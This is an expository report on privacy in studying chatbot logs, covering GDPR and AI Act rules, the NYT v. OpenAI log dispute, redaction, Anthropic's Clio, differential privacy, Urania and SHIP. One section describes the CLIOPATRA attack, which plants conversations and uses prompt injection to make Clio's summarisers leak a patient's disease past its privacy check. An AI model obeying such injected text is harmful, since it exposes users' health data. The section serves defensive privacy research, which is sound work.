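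The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers information about any identifiable person. It exempts the woman because she is writing for private reasons, but not the company that processes her message. Marc also has rights over his data, even if he has never used the assistant.

### One conversation under the GDPR

A company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Its contract with the woman can justify answering her question. For a later study, it would more likely rely on legitimate interest, which has three tests. The company must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave advice on applying these tests to AI models in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB,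 2024), and the same tests apply to chat logs. Measuring dangerous advice is a good reason to process data. The balance is harder to strike for Marc, who could hardly have expected a software company to study his diagnosis.

Health information is also in the GDPR's special categories of data, which include religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Processing such data is illegal unless one of ten exceptions applies. One is explicit consent, but the woman can consent only for herself. Another covers research and statistics, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A log of 10 million conversations will contain many sensitive items, so it is disputed how far developers can lawfully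 study remarks that users volunteer about other people.

Purpose limitation means a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. The GDPR treats statistics as a compatible purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, so estimating how common bad advice is should qualify. Using the same labels to close the woman's account would need a separate justification, because a company may not use statistical work to support decisions about particular people.

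The data minimisation rule allows a developer to process only the data it needs. If staff will read 20,000 of 10 million conversations, the developer could draw the sample as conversations arrive, keep the text of those 20,000, and keep only counts for the rest. That would cut the stored text by a factor of 500, but nobody could later search the other conversations for a problem that no one had thought of at the time.

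The GDPR does not specify how many days data may be stored. A company must decide how long it needs the data for each purpose and then delete or anonymise it, though it may keep data longer for statistics if it adds safeguards. The retention periods that developers advertise are therefore mostly their own choices, which they must be able to justify.

### Pseudonymous and anonymous records

Replacing the woman's account number with a random code makes the record pseudonymous: someone with additional information, such as the list of codes, could still connect it to her. Pseudonymous data in the developer's hands remains personal data. Data is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Removing Marc's name would not make the data anonymous, because he may be the only school bus driver in the village.

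Training a model on the conversation does not necessarily make the information anonymous either. The EDPB holds that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should examine each claim of anonymity separately. According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it and the chance of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. A small classifier that outputs only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" might well meet that test. A language model fine-tuned on the transcripts might repeat Marc's story, even after the original conversation is deleted.

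In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court considered the transfer of pseudonymous data from one organisation to another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It passed coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them that it would do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected.

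Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three holdings. Personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. But the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data, so the SRB could not avoid it by arguing that the recipient, Deloitte, couldn't identify anyone. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses identical definitions.

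The ruling could help a developer that wants to share coded transcripts with a university. If the university has no realistic way to identify anyone, the transcripts may not count as personal data for the university. The developer would still have to tell users about the recipient when it collects the data. Free text also makes it uncertain whether the university could treat the transcripts as non-personal, since anyone who reads about the bus driver could probably find him.

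### Changes still under negotiation

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would have counted as personal data only for a holder able to identify the person, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had dropped this definition from its draft by May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

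The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Three of its proposals bear on the conversation about Marc:

- A new Article 25a would explain when pseudonymised data counts as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reads it as following *EDPS v SRB*, which would help the university.
- Article 88bis concerns legitimate interest as a basis for processing data in the context of AI, which would help the developer justify its study.
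- An exception for sensitive data used in developing and operating AI systems could cover Marc's illness. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that the Council added safeguards to the Commission's version.

The privacy group noyb objects to much of this. It argues that Article 88bis would presume companies' interests to be overriding and that the Council is narrowing the definition of personal data, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Law firms report that the Council kept the definition. These accounts can largely be reconciled, because the wording of the definition can stay the same while a new article takes some coded data outside the law for some holders. None of the changes is in force. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according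 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### What consent and opt-outs cover

Opting out of model training typically stops a developer from training on a user's conversations, but not from storing them to run the service or detect abuse. Developers may still exclude conversations from users who opted out when they do research, as OpenAI did in its study of ChatGPT use.

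Cookie banners concern what a company stores on the user's device or reads from it, but the user's answer can also affect who learns about a chat. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine chat services and found 44 outside organisations receiving data, with at least one advertising or tracking service in every product. Some of these trackers became active only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. Six of the nine websites passed on material from conversations, such as web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. An automatic title like "Brother's multiple sclerosis and his job" would reveal the illness by itself. Usage data collected through such trackers also partly reflects which users accept cookies.

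Whether people must opt out or opt in strongly affects how precisely a sample can measure behaviour. For example, a behaviour might occur in 2% of recorded conversations. If 10% of all conversations are missing because users opted out, the true rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%, whatever happened in the missing conversations. If the law instead requires consent and users agree to the recording of only 10% of conversations, the range is 0.2% to 90.2%. People whom users mention have no setting to change. If a woman tells a chatbot about her brother Marc's diagnosis, whether it enters the sample depends on her choice.

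### Duties to keep logs

By contrast, the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because people ask it about these subjects. The help desk that explains a double charge is probably not high-risk either, but a system the same bank uses to decide who gets a loan would be.

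| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release |

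Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that builds a loan system on a rented model may therefore be both its provider and its deployer, while the model's developer is neither.

Article 12 requires the system to record events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes, and monitor its operation, but it does not generally require a transcript. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has a list of mandatory entries, including the time of each use and the input that led to a match. For other systems, it is unclear how much detail would satisfy a regulator.

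None of these duties applies in practice yet. The AI part of the Omnibus, which became law in summer 2026, moved the start of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so it should have little effect before those dates. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

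Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter commits signatories to monitor models after release, and suggests doing so through user feedback, reporting channels, bug bounties, public forums and privacy-preserving logging. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. But it sets no minimum sample, error rate or retention period for ordinary conversations.

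### Keeping and deleting the same record

A loan applicant might mention an illness to a bank's AI system and ask the bank two months later to delete everything. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company must keep under EU or national law, and the AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months. But the AI Act's requirement does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Each law therefore makes an exception for the other, and no court has yet had to decide how the two exceptions interact.

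Storing event records separately from text would avoid much of the conflict. The bank could keep the time, the model version, the decision and any warnings for six months, and delete the applicant's words much earlier. It could then show that the system ran and what it decided, but it might not be able to show why, which an applicant alleging discrimination would want to know.

The United States has no general federal law that limits how long an AI company may keep chats. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it would not normally protect health information that someone types into a chatbot. Some states, including California, give consumers the right to have their data deleted, except when the company has a legal duty to keep it. When a company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant evidence, even if its privacy policy promises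 deletion. During the lawsuit, the other side can demand any evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's deleted chats

The largest dispute over such evidence began in late 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Other publishers joined. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles. The publishers needed ChatGPT's logs to find out how often this happens.

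In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that the order came days after the publishers suing OpenAI asked for it, and that it covered deleted and temporary chats. The publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their history. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June because the user agreement allowed retention for legal proceedings.

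Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies processing personal data only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so the US court order could not justify keeping European users' chats on that basis. OpenAI would have needed another basis, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved.

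### How large the sample should be

OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form, and without unpacking them it can search only a few details, such as the date. OpenAI and the publishers therefore agreed to use a sample. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million after OpenAI offered 20 million. They finally accepted 20 million and chose the conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI supplied. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

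OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, which gives the sample size *n* needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. Even at the lower figure, the 95% margin of error is about 14% of the estimate. With 120 million conversations, it would be about 6%. So 20 million was enough to estimate the overall rate. The publishers had a better argument about changes over time, because 200 conversations over 24 months is only about eight a month.

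The sampling period ended six months before the preservation order, and a larger sample could not have recovered chats that users had deleted by then. If the publishers were right about who deletes chats, the sample will underestimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

### Whether to hand over every conversation

OpenAI spent months removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the 20 million conversations. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI refused and offered to search it for relevant terms and word sequences matching the publishers' articles. It offered to hand over the matching conversations and describe the rest with metadata, such as classifier labels.

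OpenAI mainly argued that de-identification does not guarantee privacy. A conversation about someone's immigration status or finances can remain sensitive without a name. The company also noted that the Times had resisted disclosing its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models. Both points are reasonable, but the proposed search would have matched words, which finds copied sentences but might miss close paraphrases. The publishers would also have had to rely on OpenAI's labels for more than 99.99% of the sample.

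In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that de-identification and the court's existing limits on who could see the evidence adequately protected users. She also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which another judge had ordered the company to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily. In December Wang refused to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations without copied text were also relevant, because OpenAI's defence depended on how else people used ChatGPT.

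Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He also rejected the argument that the court had to choose the least intrusive way of obtaining the evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these dated from before OpenAI added a filter to block reproduction of protected text. Later logs would show little about how often the model had copied articles without the filter.

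### What the sample showed, and where the case stands

In a brief filed on 23 October 2026, OpenAI reported that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

If the sample is random, 24 reproductions in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million, with a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.8. OpenAI can fairly call this rare, but it has billions of conversations in storage, and the rate implies roughly 1,200 reproductions in every billion. The count depends on how long a copied passage has to be to qualify, and it leaves out paraphrases and deleted chats.

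OpenAI may not be allowed to use the figure. On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish the company for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. The penalties could include barring OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The publishers claim that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

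The court appears not to have decided the request for sanctions. Both sides have also asked it to rule on parts of the case without a trial, including whether training on the articles was fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that both sides were still waiting for a decision.

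## Summarising conversations without exposing users

To learn what people ask and how often the answers go wrong, developers need a person or a program to read users' conversations, which can expose those users. Removing names and contact details may not be enough. OpenAI did this to 20 million conversations for the publishers suing it, and still argued that the remaining text could expose people. To limit the exposure, developers can mask personal details before anyone reads the text, show analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations, or add random noise to the results.

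### Redaction and human readers

Redaction means finding personal details in a text and masking them. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model for this task that anyone can download. According to OpenAI, the model uses context to identify which details are personal, and it can run on a user's own machine, so the unmasked text never has to leave that machine.

Ben, a writer for the software vendor Grepture, reports that Privacy Filter found 98.04% of the personal details in a public benchmark, and that 94.04% of what it masked was personal. The risk of exposing a user grows with the number of personal details in a conversation. If a conversation contains five, and the misses are independent, there is about a 9% chance that the filter misses at least one.

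Masking names would not be enough to protect Marc, the bus driver whose sister asked a chat assistant about his multiple sclerosis. His job and village could still identify him, so a filter would also have to delete either those details or the illness, and a researcher studying medical advice needs to know about the illness.

People may still read redacted conversations. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* summarises a September 2026 report by 404 Media on Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers in real conversations. The reviewers judge, for example, whether an answer addresses the question and whether it is patronising or sycophantic. They don't see usernames, and the conversations first go through an anonymisation step, but OpenAI admitted to 404 Media that this step can miss personal data,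 especially in short conversations.

Reviewers also reportedly receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which covers interests and possibly location. The summary could identify someone even if every message were well redacted, because it combines details from many conversations.

OpenAI pointed to a help page that mentions human review, but one reviewer doubted that most users know about it. The setting that allows this use is on by default for consumers and off for business and education customers. Switching it off does not remove conversations that OpenAI has already collected.

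Other companies' reviewers have seen personal data too. Smith (2025) describes interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots and saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The workers said unredacted data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Their accounts are good evidence that redaction fails in practice, but not of how often it fails.

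### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio so that analysts could study usage without reading conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version of the system, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose the conversation about Marc is one of 100,000 that Clio processes. The summaries below are invented.

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Anthropic calls the answer a facet. For Marc's sister, it might be "get advice on whether a relative with a chronic illness must tell an employer".
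2. An embedding model converts each facet into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters settle. Clio may use thousands of clusters.
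4. Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster, with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It writes a short title, such as "Advise on disclosing illness at work", and a two-sentence description.
6. A model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the candidates down to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2.

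Clio then groups the clusters under broader headings. In ordinary research, analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. The first step accounts for $45 of this because a model has to read every conversation in full.

### Anthropic's tests of Clio

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on real conversations and on artificial ones with known topics.

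| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff compared 200 summaries with the conversations | 96% were accurate |
| Staff checked 5,904 assignments to clusters | On average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong |
| Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into 20 topics | 94% correct |
| Clio sorted 19,488 artificial conversations about harmful subjects into 18 topics | 84% correct |

Accuracy on the ordinary artificial conversations was above 92% in all 15 languages tested. Wrong summaries mostly came from long conversations in which the user asked for several things. Claude wrote the artificial conversations, so they may have been easier to sort than real ones.

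These error rates are low enough for a list of popular uses, but a topic that makes up only 0.1% of use could consist mostly of misfiled conversations.

The wording of the question can cause larger errors. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly phrased question can produce misleading categories, and that the mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if analysts ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault, however small, in every one. It recommends including "nothing notable" as a possible answer to such questions.

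Anthropic also tested privacy on 5,000 conversations, using a model to score the text at each stage. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no cluster description scored below 4.

This result is weaker than it looks because there were probably few descriptions. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, and at that size 5,000 conversations would form only 50 clusters. Finding no failures among 50 descriptions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

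The result also depends on the scoring model recognising a leak. Tamkin and colleagues tested the model on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained private details the team had invented, and it classified 98% correctly. But a leak unlike those examples could get past both the privacy check and the test of that check.

### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) looked for leaks of this kind by attacking a copy of Clio on the researchers' own machines. They mixed 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection with one artificial conversation about a patient's symptoms and medical history. The attacker tried to learn the patient's disease from the cluster descriptions. The researchers repeated the attack for 100 artificial conversations.

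The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knew which models Clio used and the minimum cluster size, and could plant conversations from several accounts.

An attacker can get around a minimum cluster size by planting conversations, because the minimum protects people only if a cluster's members are unrelated. Suppose the minimum is 50 and the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. If it does not, Clio discards the 49. Any such cluster in the output therefore contains one conversation the attacker did not write.

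The planted text also contains instructions that manipulate the summarising models into repeating the target's medical details, a technique called prompt injection. Raising the minimum to 1,000 conversations would force the attacker to plant 999, and setting a minimum number of accounts would make them use more accounts. Both changes would make the attack harder, but it would still work in the same way.

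In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only when a cluster description revealed one.

| Models running Clio | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone would have been right for only 16% to 24% of the same patients. The paper's headline figure of 65% is for Qwen, a family of open-weight models that Anthropic did not write Clio's instructions for. The figure for Claude is 17%. All 17 of those answers were correct, but with so few answers, the true precision could be as low as about 84%.

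The attack also became much less effective as the dataset grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it exposed 26% of patients among 1,000 other conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The test had 100 patients, so 2% is two people. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain disclosures are a serious breach. That is reasonable for medical records, but two correct answers are too few to establish the attack's precision at that scale.

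The clearest failure was in Clio's automated privacy check, which the team tested separately. The check flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. It assessed each detail on its own and did not account for an attacker combining them.

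### Anthropic's reply and the privacy audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk, and listed defences it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic said that an attack using planted conversations was possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It explained that it publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

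Random sampling is probably the strongest of these obstacles. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation has a 0.1% chance of selection, and the attacker cannot raise that chance. The attacker would also have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit of the clusters it was about to release from a pilot with outside researchers. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic responded that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and change how Claude writes descriptions.

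Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit does not rule out their attack. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance and plant conversations to match. Anthropic had considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not someone who does both. An attacker who doesn't know the design might need to plant millions of conversations, but Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports of misuse as evidence that malicious groups routinely operate on that scale.

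The audit is useful evidence about what a reader can learn from finished clusters, but it provides little evidence about planting because the Imperial team worked from clusters that already existed. However, nobody has demonstrated the attack on Anthropic's live system, where both sampling and human review would hinder it.

Other companies' systems may have related weaknesses. For its study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI redacted messages with an internal tool, also called Privacy Filter, and assigned them labels from fixed lists. It published only results that combined at least 100 users. Fixed labels leave no free-text description for an attacker to manipulate. But Annamalai and colleagues say, without having tested it, that an attacker could still add accounts to bring a small group up to the 100-user minimum.

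### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds whatever an attacker knows or plants. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A randomised method *M* satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + *δ*

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. At *ε* = 1, e^*ε* is about 2.7, so a result with a 10% chance of appearing without the conversation about Marc can have at most about a 27% chance with it, plus *δ*. The *δ* term is a small extra allowance, such as one in a million. A reader who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the conversation was included.

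A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. At *ε* = 25, the factor is about 72 billion, which is no meaningful limit.

The definition covers every possible dataset, including one in which an attacker wrote all but one of the conversations, so planting conversations can't get around it. But it does not prevent general discoveries, which others can apply to individuals. If a study found that people with multiple sclerosis often lose their driving jobs, Marc's employer could draw conclusions about him even if the study had never used his sister's conversation.

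A developer can publish a count with this protection by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a value *x* is proportional to e^(−|*x*|/*b*) and *b* sets the spread. One extra record changes the count by at most 1, which changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*). Setting *b* = 1/*ε* keeps that factor within e^*ε*. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*, or about 1.4 at *ε* = 1.

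This protects one conversation, but a user may have many. If a user can contribute up to 50 conversations, removing that user can change the count by 50, so the noise has to be 50 times larger.

| What *ε* = 1 protects | Standard deviation of the noise | Relative to a count of 3,000 | Relative to a count of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1.4 | 0.05% | 3.5% |
| A user with up to 50 conversations | 71 | 2.4% | 177% |

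A developer that protects users this way must also limit how many conversations it includes from each user, for example to the first 50, which reduces the influence of heavy users on the result.

The privacy loss adds up over repeated releases. If a company publishes a new count every week at *ε* = 1, the simplest guarantee for someone who uses the service all year is *ε* = 52.

### Why small categories vanish

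Adding noise to the counts is enough to protect users only if the developer fixes the list of categories in advance. If the categories come from the conversations, their names can reveal private details. A category called "school bus drivers with multiple sclerosis" shows that somebody wrote about such a driver, whatever count appears beside it.

One solution is to add noise to each category's count and publish the category only if the result exceeds a threshold. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, use this one:

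threshold = 1 + *σ* × *Φ*⁻¹(1 − *δ*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of normally distributed noise. *Φ*⁻¹(1 − *δ*), the inverse of the normal distribution, is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability *δ*. For *δ* = one in a million, it is about 4.75, so with *σ* = 10 the threshold is about 48.5.

| True number of conversations in the category | Chance that the category appears |
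|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 49 | 52% |
| 50 | 56% |
| 70 | 98% |

The rows for 49 and 50 show why this rule resists planted conversations better than Clio's fixed minimum. Suppose an attacker plants 49 conversations in a category to find out whether a target's conversation is also in it. With a fixed minimum of 50, the category appears only if the target's conversation is there. With the noisy threshold, it appears 52% of the time without the target's conversation and 56% of the time with it, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

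The threshold will also almost always remove a real category of 30 conversations. Studying several things at once raises the threshold further, because the total privacy limit has to cover every step. If a developer divides the same limit equally among five attributes with three levels of detail each, the noise in each of the 15 steps grows by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. Since each step also gets a smaller share of *δ*, the threshold rises from 48.5 to about 205.

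### Urania and SHIP

These methods work on counts, so a system must turn conversations into something it can count before applying them. Urania, which Liu and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, is a differentially private counterpart to Clio. A model extracts keywords from each conversation, and Urania keeps only those that pass a private selection step like the threshold above. It forms clusters with a differentially private version of k-means and bases the cluster descriptions on the keywords.

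Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack against a worst-case version of Urania that used the possible diseases as its keywords. The table shows how often the attacker answered correctly.

| Models | Clio | Urania, *ε* = 50 | Urania, *ε* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

Urania reduced the attacker's precision because its noise sometimes added a disease to a description when nobody in the cluster had mentioned it, which would also mislead an honest analyst. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that both values of *ε* are far too large for the mathematical guarantee to mean much. They chose these values to allow a comparison with Clio's privacy check, so the results don't show how useful Urania's descriptions would be at a strict setting such as *ε* = 1.

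Liu and colleagues themselves found that Urania loses a lot of useful information, such as coverage of topics, even with weak privacy settings. Their own attack on Clio, which tested whether a particular conversation was in the data, mostly failed. CLIOPATRA later succeeded with a different method, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe. Peter Kairouz of Google co-authored CLIOPATRA, Urania and SHIP, which gives him an interest in the comparison, but others can check the attack using its published details.

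SHIP, released in October 2026, is meant to keep more detail. Urania's clusters can show that many people discuss headaches, but not which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. SHIP requires analysts to write down their questions first, and then works as follows:

1. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer the questions, such as "symptom" and "suggested test".
2. Another model reads the conversations and proposes categories for each attribute. SHIP keeps only those whose noisy counts pass the threshold.
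3. A further model suggests categories that may be missing, using general knowledge and the categories that have already passed. It might add "rare neurological illness" without having seen any conversation about one. SHIP then sorts the conversations again and repeats the process at finer levels of detail.
4. An algorithm called AIM measures noisy totals for combinations of categories and generates a table of artificial records that roughly matches them.

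Analysts can query the artificial table as often as they like without further privacy loss, because they never return to the conversations.

Chen and colleagues tested SHIP by having a model answer questions using only the released material. On WildChat, the model's accuracy on questions with definite answers averaged 12.7 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method. On open-ended questions, the gain was 9.0 points on F1, a score that combines correctness with completeness. Both comparisons are with other private methods, so they don't show how much accuracy an analyst loses by not reading the original data.

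SHIP still has trouble with some questions, such as those about long conversations that keep changing topic. Analysts must also choose their questions in advance, so the table may lack the information needed to investigate an unexpected problem.

Both Urania and SHIP protect single records rather than users. If a method guarantees *ε* = 1 for each conversation, a person with 50 conversations may have a guarantee of only *ε* = 50. Both also let the developer's computers access the original text. Google has combined noisy counts with hardware-protected processing to address this.

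### Hiding rare cases and finding rare harms

If a minimum group size hides 30 people with an unusual illness to protect their privacy, it also hides the problem when 30 people receive the same dangerous advice about that illness. It can leave small language communities out of the results too.

Differential privacy quantifies this conflict. Suppose a developer wants an alarm that goes off with 95% probability if the records contain a single conversation about making a weapon, and with 1% probability if they contain none. That one conversation would multiply the chance of an alarm by 95, so the privacy limit, *ε*, would have to be at least 4.6. At *ε* = 1 and the same 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm would detect a single such conversation at most about 2.7% of the time.

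Detection becomes possible when there are more cases. If the developer names the category in advance and counts it with Laplace noise at *ε* = 1, seven conversations are enough for an alarm with those error rates. If the guarantee covers users with up to 50 conversations each, it takes about 310. Both figures assume the classifier makes no mistakes. A harm nobody named in advance is harder to find because its category must first pass the publication threshold.

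Anthropic deals with the conflict by running Clio differently for safety work. According to Tamkin and colleagues, these runs drop the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic used such runs to find a network of automated accounts generating text for search-engine spam. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but their similarity revealed the operation. The privacy results for Clio's research output therefore don't apply to its safety runs.

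Clio would find patterns across many conversations even without these protections, and its developers say it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic relies on other safeguards to detect such cases, including classifiers that flag individual conversations. Authorised staff then read some of the flagged conversations.

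## Analysing data that the developer cannot read

Clio, Urania and SHIP limit what analysts see, but the developer's computers still process the original conversations. Users have to trust that the developer runs the software it describes and that nobody copies the text. Some processors let people outside the developer check part of this themselves.

### Protected hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area designed to run code on data without letting the machine's operator read or alter that data. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, even with full control of the operating system.

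Encryption doesn't tell users which program is running in the protected area. It could be one that decrypts conversations and sends them straight to the developer's staff. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running, addresses this problem:

1. When a program loads, the processor calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
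2. The processor signs the hash, together with an encryption key for the program, using a secret key that belongs to the chip.
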